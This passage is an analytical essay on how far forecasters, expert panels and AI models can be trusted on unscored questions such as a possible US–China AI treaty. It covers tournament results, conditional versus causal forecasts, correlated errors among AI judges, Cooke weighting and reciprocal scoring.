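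A year before *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), De Neufville argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but has since started working with an AI forecasting company and changed position. De Neufville now thinks the AI systems' main advantage is speed. In half an hour a model can do research that would take a person a week, so it can ground almost every part of a forecast in historical base rates and detailed analysis, where people fall back on judgment. If this is right, the advantage should shrink for a first US–China arms-control treaty, because the closest comparison class has no cases in it.

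### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the closest thing to a direct test of whether a good forecasting record carries over. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some questions would resolve within a few years, while others were about catastrophes by 2100. The organizers wanted to find out whether participants with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether those who were accurate in the short run differed from the rest in their views about the long run.

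When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Institute split participants into four groups by accuracy on those questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

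In a follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all subject experts, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The skeptical group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. If short-run accuracy carried over strongly to long-run questions, we would expect the most accurate forecasters to give similar estimates of the long-run risk, since they would all be fairly close to the truth. But the most accurate participants in the earlier tournament did not lean consistently towards either group's view.

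That does not show that r is zero. The participants were all rather good; members of the public who answered the same questions scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The most and least accurate of the tournament's main groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, so there was little variation in skill with which to detect a correlation. With only 38 questions, luck could also have distorted the ranking. A test with a wider range of forecasters and more resolved questions might find a connection that this one missed.

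A more serious problem is that the short-run questions rewarded people who habitually expect little to change. Individual participants, including superforecasters, failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Much of the disagreement over AI catastrophe, or over an unprecedented treaty, is about whether things will continue as they are. A good score earned by expecting little to change is therefore poor evidence about who is right in those disagreements.

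Forecasts of AI progress show how this habit can go wrong. The tournament's superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved on the International Mathematical Olympiad and three tests of language models' knowledge, reading and mathematics. The subject experts had given 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. But both groups overestimated progress in some climate technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million, while the actual figure was 0.01 million.

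Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, recalls a starker example. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, by the end of the year. AI solved one within months.

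Some AI forecasts have been closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. The median was 12.6 percentage points too low for a test of simple computer tasks and about 20 points too low for a cybersecurity test. These forecasts were made about one year ahead and the tournament's about three, which may explain some of the difference in accuracy.

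We should therefore check which subjects and time spans a forecasting record covers. A superforecaster with excellent results on elections and wars deserves some trust on whether Washington and Beijing will open talks. Those results are much weaker support for judgments about how capable AI will be in 2029 and how alarmed the two governments will be by then, and a forecast about the treaty needs both. The next large batch of the tournament's questions resolves in 2030, when it may become clearer whether forecasters who are more accurate over three years are also more accurate over eight.

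### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal one

Even a forecaster with a perfect record could mislead a president who needs to know what effect an action would have, because tournaments score predictions of what will happen. De Neufville argues more generally that the probability of an outcome is of little use to decision-makers by itself, because they also need to know why it is likely and what would make it more or less likely. Conditional forecasts seem to solve this problem. We could ask for the probability of a treaty with and without a summit between the two presidents, and treat the difference as the summit's effect.

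An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose that US–China relations are good half the time and bad half the time. The presidents hold a summit in 80% of good periods and 20% of bad ones. A treaty follows in 60% of good periods and 10% of bad ones, whether or not there was a summit, so by assumption the summit does nothing. In 100 periods we would then see this:

| Relations | Summits | Treaties after a summit | Periods without a summit | Treaties without a summit |
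|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (50 periods) | 40 | 24 | 10 | 6 |
| Bad (50 periods) | 10 | 1 | 40 | 4 |
| All | 50 | 25 | 50 | 10 |

Treaties follow 25 of the 50 summits (50%), but only 10 of the 50 periods without a summit (20%). Good relations produce treaties, and summits take place mostly when relations are already good. Summits therefore appear to make a treaty two and a half times as likely.

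To find the effect of the summit itself, we have to imagine that the presidents hold one regardless of how relations stand. Statisticians write this as do(summit), to distinguish it from merely observing a summit:

P(treaty | summit) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50

P(treaty | do(summit)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35

The first line weights good relations at 0.8 because 40 of the 50 summits happen in good periods. The second weights them at 0.5 because relations are good half the time overall. The calculation for deliberately holding no summit is the same as the second line, so it also gives 35% and the effect is zero.

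Scoring does not correct this mistake and can reward it. Suppose we ask forecasters today about a summit in 2029, when nobody knows how relations will stand. If the summit takes place, a forecaster who said 50% has an expected Brier score of 0.25. One who said 35%, the right figure for a president thinking of calling a summit regardless of how relations stand, has an expected score of 0.5 × 0.65² + 0.5 × 0.35² ≈ 0.27, which is worse. Over many such questions, the first forecaster would be well calibrated and would rise in the rankings. The first forecaster's answers would also pass a consistency check, which tests whether a set of answers can all be true together, because 50% with a summit and 20% without one are compatible with 35% overall.

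Alexander, after talking to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, writes that a test about a year earlier found AI systems significantly worse on even ordinary conditional questions than on standard questions, apparently because they did not fully grasp the concept. The people he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. They were preparing a better measurement, due within a few months. Models have improved so quickly that the year-old result may no longer hold, but a strong score on ForecastBench's usual questions cannot show whether they now handle conditional ones well.

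Forecasters can get from conditional forecasts to causal ones by comparing cases that share the same background conditions. In the example, an analyst who separates periods of good and bad relations finds treaties in 60% of the good periods and 10% of the bad ones, with or without a summit, so the summit's apparent effect disappears. Real cases have many other background conditions, and Alexander suggests that AI could work through every combination of them. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, far too many for a panel of people but manageable for a machine. At least one company already does something similar, although there are no studies of how well it works.

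The main difficulty is choosing the right conditions, and more computing power would not remove it. If a private message between the leaders leads to both the summit and the treaty, and the forecaster has never heard of it, the summit will still get credit for the message's effect. Adding the wrong condition can be just as harmful. Suppose summits really do help, and one held in a bad period has an even chance of turning relations good, which raises the chance of a treaty from 10% to 35%. An analyst who records the state of relations after the summit will again find a 60% chance of a treaty when relations are good and 10% when they are bad, with or without a summit, and will wrongly conclude that the summit achieved nothing. To avoid this error, the analyst has to know what causes what, which is part of what we hoped to learn from the forecaster.

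### Worlds that researchers can run twice

Some causal forecasts can be checked. If a ministry assigns places in a training program by lottery, forecasters can predict the program's effect and later compare their figures with the result. Governments can't randomize enough summits to learn their effects, so researchers have turned to simulations, where they can replay the same events with one thing changed.

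IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, used this approach in a program called FOCUS, which aimed to improve the lessons that analysts draw from the past. An analyst who concludes that a different method would have prevented an intelligence failure is making a claim about events that never happened. The program looked for reliable ways to judge such claims, and tested them by having hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. According to IARPA, FOCUS helped analysts say correctly how history would have differed if someone had acted otherwise. But IARPA's account includes no accuracy figures, so readers can't easily judge how much the methods helped or whether the improvement extended to real events.

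The more recent *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) measures forecasting skill using Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival civilizations found cities, develop technology, negotiate and fight. A forecaster reads a report on the state of a game at turn 60 and gives probabilities for later turns, such as whether a civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. To create a causal question, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing and let the copy play on. Because the two versions are identical up to the change and the researchers chose the change, no hidden factor such as good relations can have caused both the change and what follows.

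In pilot runs they tried two changes: turning a civilization's government into a republic, and adding 500 gold to its treasury. For each, they compared a model's original forecast with the one it gave after learning of the change, scoring both against what happened in the altered game. All nine models in the main comparison did slightly better on average after learning of the change, by between 0.029 and 0.057 for the republic and between 0.013 and 0.062 for the gold. Some of the gain from the gold may come from simple arithmetic, because one group of questions asks how large a treasury will be.

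A separate check on another model, Claude Opus 4.5, was less reassuring. Its Brier score stayed about the same when the researchers gave it a condition that changed nothing (0.165 compared with 0.169). When they told it about the switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360, far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was responding to the content of the condition and not merely to the word "if". That seems right, but the result also shows that a model can take an action into account and still be badly wrong about its effects.

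Luck also affects these scores, because the pilots compared forecasts with a single outcome in the altered game. Suppose a change raises the chance of an event from 40% to 60%, and we play each version once, with independent random events. The event will happen only in the altered game 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and only in the original 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). The other 48% of the time, the two games will agree and the change will seem to have had no effect. Playing each version many times with different random events would address this, because forecasters could be scored against how often the event occurs. Lee and colleagues propose this as an extension, which isn't possible with real history.

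The models were not very good at forecasting Freeciv. On the ordinary yes-or-no questions, the best of the nine, GPT-5.1, had an average Brier score of 0.220, only a little better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The group's average rose on longer-range questions, from 0.205 at 30 turns to 0.264 at 210 turns, which is worse than always answering 50%. The models also underestimated the chance of bad outcomes. On the longest-range treasury questions, about half the outcomes fell below the models' 10th-percentile forecasts, when only about a tenth should have. All nine models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. There is no useful human comparison yet. In a pilot, the combined forecasts of ten people did no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

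Across 30 models, performance on Freeciv's ordinary questions had a correlation of 0.43 with performance on ForecastBench's dataset questions, so skill carries over to some extent between the game and the real world. The correlation between skill at ordinary forecasts and skill at causal ones would be more useful to a president, because real outcomes regularly test the first skill but hardly ever the second. Researchers could calculate it in Freeciv, where both kinds of question get answers. Lee and colleagues don't report it, and they describe their causal tests as demonstrations too small to be a full benchmark. With only two kinds of change and eleven game worlds in the main question set, a correlation would not mean much yet.

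Even in a larger test, the game would differ from diplomacy. Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill at predicting them may not transfer to opponents who adapt as people do. The computer players also don't consider why a rival has changed its government. If Washington proposed talks on limiting AI training, officials in Beijing would want to know why, and their conclusion would affect whether they joined the talks.

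## What does agreement among experts show?

A government that cannot find a forecaster with a relevant record can still ask several experts about the treaty and see whether they agree. Their agreement is evidence for a claim only if they would have been less likely to agree on it had it been false. Ten analysts who reached the same view after studying the question separately may meet that condition, but ten who all relied on the same briefing do not, because they would have agreed whether the briefing was right or wrong.

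### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority vote can be more reliable than one person's judgment. His jury theorem, as *Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets it out, covers a question with two possible answers, one of them right. An odd number of judges vote independently, and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right. The majority becomes more reliable with every two judges added, and its reliability approaches certainty as the panel grows.

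If eleven judges are each right 60% of the time, the chance that at least six of them are right is

P(majority right) = Σ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to 11, ≈ 0.75.

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. A majority of three such judges would be right 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 would be right about 98% of the time.

The theorem also works in reverse. When each judge is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the majority less likely to be right. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of eleven is right about 25% of the time. We can't assume that political experts are right more than half the time, given that Tetlock found specialists barely more accurate than chance. We can't tell from their votes either, because, as Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for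 multiple AI advisers*, a panel whose members are all wrong looks just like one whose members are all right.

Unanimity should be rare on hard questions. Eleven independent judges who are each right 60% of the time would all vote the same way only about once in 270 questions. If eleven experts agree that a treaty is out of reach, either the question was easier than it seemed or they did not judge it independently. A split vote is normal even for a good panel, though a narrow one deserves less trust. In an example from Sasahara and colleagues, the majority of fourteen independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time is correct 94% of the time, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6.

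The theorem does not apply to questions that have no right answer. If experts agree that a treaty's safety benefits are worth its economic cost, they may agree only because they share values that other citizens don't.

### What shared errors cost

Real experts read the same journals and talk to the same officials, so they tend to make the same mistakes. We can measure this with the correlation between their errors, r. If each judge's error has variance σ², the average error of n judges has variance σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n. The average error of m independent judges has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judges the panel is worth:

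m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Ten judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent judges. A hundred are equivalent to 1.98, and no panel with that correlation can reach 2, because the equivalent number of independent judges, m, never exceeds 1/r, where r is the correlation.

The formula shows how much averaging reduces the judges' random errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the formula does not predict how often the majority will be right. It also does not account for a bias that every judge has on every question, such as a general tendency to underestimate diplomacy.

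We can calculate this correlation only from questions with known answers, so for treaties that governments never attempted, we have to use a figure from other subjects, as we do with forecasters' records.

### Many AI answers, few independent opinions

An official can now put the treaty question to an AI model thirty times for very little money. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested how much such repetition reduces error. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 estimation questions in the style of "how many piano tuners work in Chicago?" Averaging thirty answers from one model typically reduced the error by 1.7%. If the errors had been independent and unbiased, averaging would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

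Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models check each answer in a set ten times. On the main part of their test, the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Both studies used fairly small models, and larger ones might vary more. Changing the instructions may not help much, though. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that giving copies of one model different reasoning strategies did not make them err differently on competition mathematics.

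Asking models from different companies helps, but less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

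Later studies have measured the correlation for panels of AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Hossain and colleagues had models pick the better of two answers to a prompt, and the judges in *SynthAVE* (2026) checked labels for products sold online. The tasks differ, so the correlations below are only roughly comparable.

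| Study | Panel | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 answers from one model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 answers from different models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 developers | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
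| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |

Shared errors make unanimous verdicts much less reliable than they look. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while equally accurate independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. Across all items, the majority of the panel was right 72.0% of the time, about as often as the best single model (71.8%), while independent judges would have reached 94%. Human annotators shared fewer errors, and a panel of them was equivalent to 5.8 independent judges on the same items. But the answer key was the majority view of a hundred annotators, which may have favored the humans.

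A majority vote can even be less accurate than the panel's best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. On a question without an answer key, however, nobody knows which model is best, so a panel may still be the sensible choice.

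The studies don't establish that similar training data causes these shared errors, though it is the obvious explanation. Some questions may mislead everyone, and a mistake in the answer key would count as a shared error by every model that was right. In forecasting, chance can also make errors look shared. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reported a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 Metaculus questions, with error defined as the forecast minus the outcome. By that measure, two forecasters who both correctly gave each of a hundred events a 60% chance would have a correlation of 1.

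A panel can be accurate even when its members' errors are highly correlated. Hossain and colleagues tested three frontier models whose majority was right 93% of the time. The ten judges built from small open models erred far more independently, but their majority was right only 60% of the time on the same items, counting ties as wrong. Mixing models can also help in forecasting. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) reports that the best combination of models never relied on one alone, and that Grok 4 was the hardest to replace, although it ranked third by itself, because its forecasts differed most from the others'. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues in which the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people on 31 questions.

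### Delphi rounds and Cooke's weights

Researchers have long tried to organize expert panels so that agreement is better evidence. In the Delphi method, experts answer separately and anonymously. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, the experts revise their answers, and the process repeats for a few rounds. Anonymity is meant to stop experts from deferring to the most senior person on the panel, while the exchange of reasons lets them correct oversights.

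In an early trial published in 1963, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, asked seven experts how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to reduce US arms production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and the last from 167 to 360. Nobody has been able to check whether the later answers were better. The narrower range is weak evidence that they were, because people also converge when they defer to the group.

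AI models can also converge without becoming more accurate. Fortuna and Bertalanič had teams of models read one another's answers and revise their own. By the third round, the spread within a team had fallen by 93%, but the error its members shared was almost unchanged. In a second set of trials, models that revised their answers without seeing any others improved at least as much as models that saw them.

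The statistician Roger Cooke's method, also called the classical model, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, a 2019 study, applied the method to a policy question. Specialists estimated how food prices would change under different Brexit scenarios, giving a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate. They also answered related calibration questions whose answers only the analysts knew. Only one scenario could come about, so events could never test all of the estimates, but the calibration questions gave some evidence of each expert's reliability.

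Each expert gets two scores on the calibration questions. For a good calibration score, ranges that the expert expects to contain the truth 90% of the time should do so for about nine answers in ten. The information score rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be right by saying "between zero and a billion". Before any scaling,

weight = calibration score × information score,

and experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. Suppose one expert scores 0.5 for calibration and 1.0 for information, and another scores 0.05 and 2.0. Their products are 0.5 and 0.1, so the first gets 83% of the weight, even though the second gave much narrower ranges.

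Experts seem to need some such test. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, reported that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. How much the weighting adds is less clear. In a review of 45 older studies, it beat equal weights in 44. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that the review scored the results with Cooke's own formula, on the same questions that had set the weights. Good results on those questions don't prove that the weights were well chosen.

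A fairer test uses some of the calibration questions to set the weights and the others to score the result. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 later studies when scored on the same questions used to set them, and in 26 when scored on questions that had been held back. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) reanalyzed the 45 older studies with a different scoring rule. Its own statistical method usually did better than Cooke's, but its advantage over a randomly chosen expert was larger.

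Much of the benefit may come simply from asking experts for ranges. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) found that combining experts' full ranges and then taking the middle of the result improved on combining their middle estimates by 46% with equal weights and 65% with performance weights. More than two thirds of the gain therefore required no weighting. Averaging single guesses is risky in any case, since Cooke (2026) found in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that experts' errors include misses so extreme that the average may never stabilize.

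The weights are also based on few questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's objection that ten questions are too few to show whether an expert is well calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. For the AI treaty, analysts could write calibration questions about past arms-control talks, inspections and chip exports. Good answers would be a reason to trust an expert on those subjects, but weighting could not correct a mistake about AI diplomacy that all the experts shared.

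### A test with agreement as its answer key

Some researchers have gone further and treated expert agreement as the ground truth. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. This task has no clear criteria of success, and competent people may disagree on it, so the test scores models on how often they match the preferences of experienced safety researchers.

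The team started with 93 human-written proposals and had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, infer questions that might have prompted them. After adding some questions of its own and discarding others, the team had 45. The model then wrote three new proposals for each question. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals, with four assigned to each question. They first scored the proposals alone from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, the team compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion.

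Before discussion, researchers agreed with the other pair 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, overall agreement was 49%. Agreement rose only among judgments held with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. These made up just 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion, so the increase could easily be luck. Baig and colleagues do have some evidence that discussion adds information, since simply averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57% agreement, but that figure rests on only 44 comparisons.

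For the final test, the team kept pairs of proposals where a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other, and allowed no proposal to appear more than ten times. On the 92 remaining pairs, the other researchers' scores matched that researcher's preference 77% of the time. The team drew each proposal's score at random from the other pair of researchers, so the two scores could come from different people. On the 50 pairs where the same outside researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

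The 19 AI models scored between 41% and 60%. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, was only narrowly above chance, given a margin of error of about ten percentage points on each score. Fable 5 was right 69% of the time when the two proposals answered different questions, but only 31% of the time when they answered the same question and the model could see it. The models' explanations suggest they often preferred the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 percentage points on the same-question pairs, though there were only 18 of these.

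The filter could produce much of the rise to 77% without improving anyone's judgment. Suppose some pairs are so clear that every researcher agrees, and the rest are toss-ups on which any two researchers agree half the time. Agreement of 53% then means that 6% of the pairs are clear, because 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.5 = 0.53, and agreement of 77% means that 54% are clear. In this simplified model, the filter raises agreement just by removing most of the toss-ups.

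This is reasonable because an exam needs questions with dependable answers. Baig and colleagues also selected pairs by confidence and score gap instead of keeping only those on which the other researchers agreed. In 16 of the 92 cases, a majority of the other researchers rejected the chosen answer, and those cases stayed in. But the team used the same data to confirm that these filters raised agreement, so 77% may be slightly too high. One researcher also supplied about 40% of the answers, so the test partly measures how well a model predicts that person's taste.

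A larger problem is that the filter tends to drop contested cases, where people most need advice. An AI model sorted 129 of the researchers' disagreements by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can fix both. But 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalize, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. These resemble disagreements about whether a treaty is feasible and whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. A high score on the clear pairs would be weak evidence that a model could handle such disagreements. A model would also lose marks for noticing a flaw that all the researchers had missed.

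### When political experts agreed and were wrong

Political experts have sometimes agreed that something was out of reach shortly before it happened. In November 1977, Israeli intelligence did not think Egypt was ready for peace, and the head of the army warned publicly that President Anwar Sadat's planned visit to Jerusalem might be a trick. The two countries signed a peace treaty sixteen months later. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister invited governments to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel landmines within fourteen months. Many arms-control diplomats thought this was unrealistic because recent United Nations talks had produced only partial limits. But 122 governments signed on time.

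The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the landmine ban, so sceptics who meant that a ban including the great powers was infeasible were right. This matters for an AI treaty, which would achieve little without the United States and China.

Experts can also all be too optimistic at once. In the autumn of 1993, most observers in Washington expected Congress to pass some version of President Clinton's health-care reform, but its supporters gave up a year later.

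We can't tell from these cases how often expert agreement is wrong, because people remember the surprises and forget the many proposals that failed as everyone predicted. Mistaken pessimism is also harder to detect than mistaken optimism, because we discover it only if someone ignores the experts, tries and succeeds, as Sadat and the Canadians did.

Defenders of expert panels can reply that officials have to rely on someone, and that the usual alternative is a single adviser. They have a mathematical argument on their side. For any set of forecasts,

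squared error of the average forecast = average squared error of the forecasts − their variance.

Suppose one expert gives the treaty a 20% chance and another gives it 60%. If there is no treaty, their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.20, while their average forecast of 40% scores 0.16. If there is a treaty, the experts' scores average 0.40 and the average forecast scores 0.36. Either way, the average forecast scores 0.04 better than the experts do on average, so we know the size of the advantage without knowing the outcome. This holds even when the experts' errors are highly correlated.

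Averaging a panel's forecasts guarantees only that the expected squared error is no larger than that of a randomly chosen member. The best member may do better than the average, but officials can't identify that person without answers to check. The advantage of averaging equals the variance of the forecasts, so it shrinks as the experts agree more and disappears when they all give the same number. This argument for panels therefore supports consulting several experts, but gives no extra reason to trust them when they are unanimous.

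An official assembling a panel on the treaty should therefore look for people likely to make different mistakes and collect their estimates before they meet. A former arms-control negotiator, a specialist who reads Chinese government documents, and an engineer who knows what inspectors could detect in a data center would probably share fewer errors than three analysts from the same institute.

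## Can honest judgment be rewarded when no answer will arrive?

Even a well-chosen panel may give poor answers if its members have no reason to be careful or candid. When the outcome will be known, they have a reason, because their forecasts can be graded with the Brier score. But an analyst who is asked whether two governments could have reached a treaty they never attempted can't be scored this way. The analyst can say what the minister wants to hear, take a bold position to attract attention, or guess after five minutes, and no score will ever make them look worse than a colleague who spent a month on the question.

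In theory, a scoring rule rewards honest forecasts even if there is only a small chance of an outcome to score. Suppose a forecaster estimates the chance of a treaty if both governments make a serious attempt, and there is a 10% chance that they will. The forecast then has a 10% chance of receiving a Brier score, and the honest figure still gives the best expected result. But the incentive shrinks in proportion to the chance of being scored. For a forecaster who believes 40%, reporting 60% would normally add 0.04 points to the expected penalty, but here it adds only 0.004. It adds nothing for a causal forecast or a question about the past that no event can settle.

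Researchers have therefore looked for ways to score people by comparing their answers with each other's. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 of them. The simplest rewards two people when their answers match, and a 2004 online game used it to get players to label images. It works for common knowledge but discourages people from using expertise. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because a partner is unlikely to know the species. Two analysts working under this rule would both call the treaty infeasible if they thought that was the usual opinion.

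### Predicting what other good forecasters will say

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for matching the typical opinion of others, and tries to make that opinion worth matching. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed recruiting forecasters with strong records and dividing them into two teams that cannot communicate. Each forecaster earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. Alexander gave the optimistic case in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* that if all the teams expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

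The incentive depends heavily on that expectation. If the penalty is the squared distance from the other team's median, a forecaster does best by reporting what they expect that median to be. Someone who gives the treaty a 40% chance but expects the other team's median to be 20% would do best to report 20%. If they care equally about being right and about the prize, their best report is 30%.

Karger and colleagues illustrate the danger with three people who estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century and win a prize only if their answers agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modeling. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. The low-effort solutions disappear if everyone expects careful work to lead them all to the same figure and knows that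 at least one of the three will always do that work.

Large teams are meant to solve the lynx problem. Suppose a forecaster has found an obscure article and thinks each member of the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it too. The chance that a team of 50 misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the forecaster can safely use it. Large teams don't help with information only one person could have, such as a private conversation with a negotiator.

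In their first study, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly assigned people to three groups, each with $100 prizes. In the first group, the prizes went to the most accurate forecasters. In the second, they went to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the third, they went to people drawn at random. The errors below are in standard deviations from the third group's average, so lower is better.

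| Group | People | Median error, best estimates | Median error, full ranges | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

For best estimates, reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring on outcomes (p = 0.40) and clearly better than random prizes (p = 0.001). For the full ranges, it did slightly worse than scoring on outcomes (p = 0.03).

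Lehmann points out that this was an easier test than the method's name suggests. The participants were predicting superforecasters' answers rather than those of people like themselves. They probably expected the superforecasters to be closer to the truth than they were, so an honest best guess was the obvious strategy. The superforecasters were also competing for prizes based on real outcomes. On the treaty question, the panel would have no outcome to aim at either, and the study did not test whether the incentive still works in that case.

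The second study did use questions without answers. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated US deaths from COVID-19 with no new policy, under each of eleven policies, and under two combinations of policies. Their instructions were to assume that the government introduced each policy immediately and that all else stayed the same, so the forecasts were causal, not merely conditional. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with correlations of 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for 2021, though they had never communicated with each other. They expected the most from combining a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they thought would save over 40,000 lives in 2020.

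The agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, although Karger and colleagues treat it as encouraging, because the forecasters were competing to agree and had read many of the same epidemiological models. Later research supported some of their rankings, such as the low ones for contact tracing and for a ban on gatherings of more than 50. But the forecasters ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found little evidence for such orders.

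The forecasts that assumed no new policies could be compared with events, and they were far too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the actual number was just under 379,000. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, but the country had recorded nearly 317,000 deaths by late September. A forecaster who had foreseen the true figures would almost certainly have earned a smaller bonus than one who shared the general optimism. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes departed from their beliefs, by 15% on average.

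There is better evidence that such incentives make people work harder. In an experiment that Lehmann describes, participants guessed which of two boxes was the "true" one, and could earn clues by doing extra unpaid tasks. People whose pay depended on the true box did the most extra tasks. People whose pay depended on other participants' answers did fewer, but still more than those on a flat fee, and the extra clues made their guesses more accurate.

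### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

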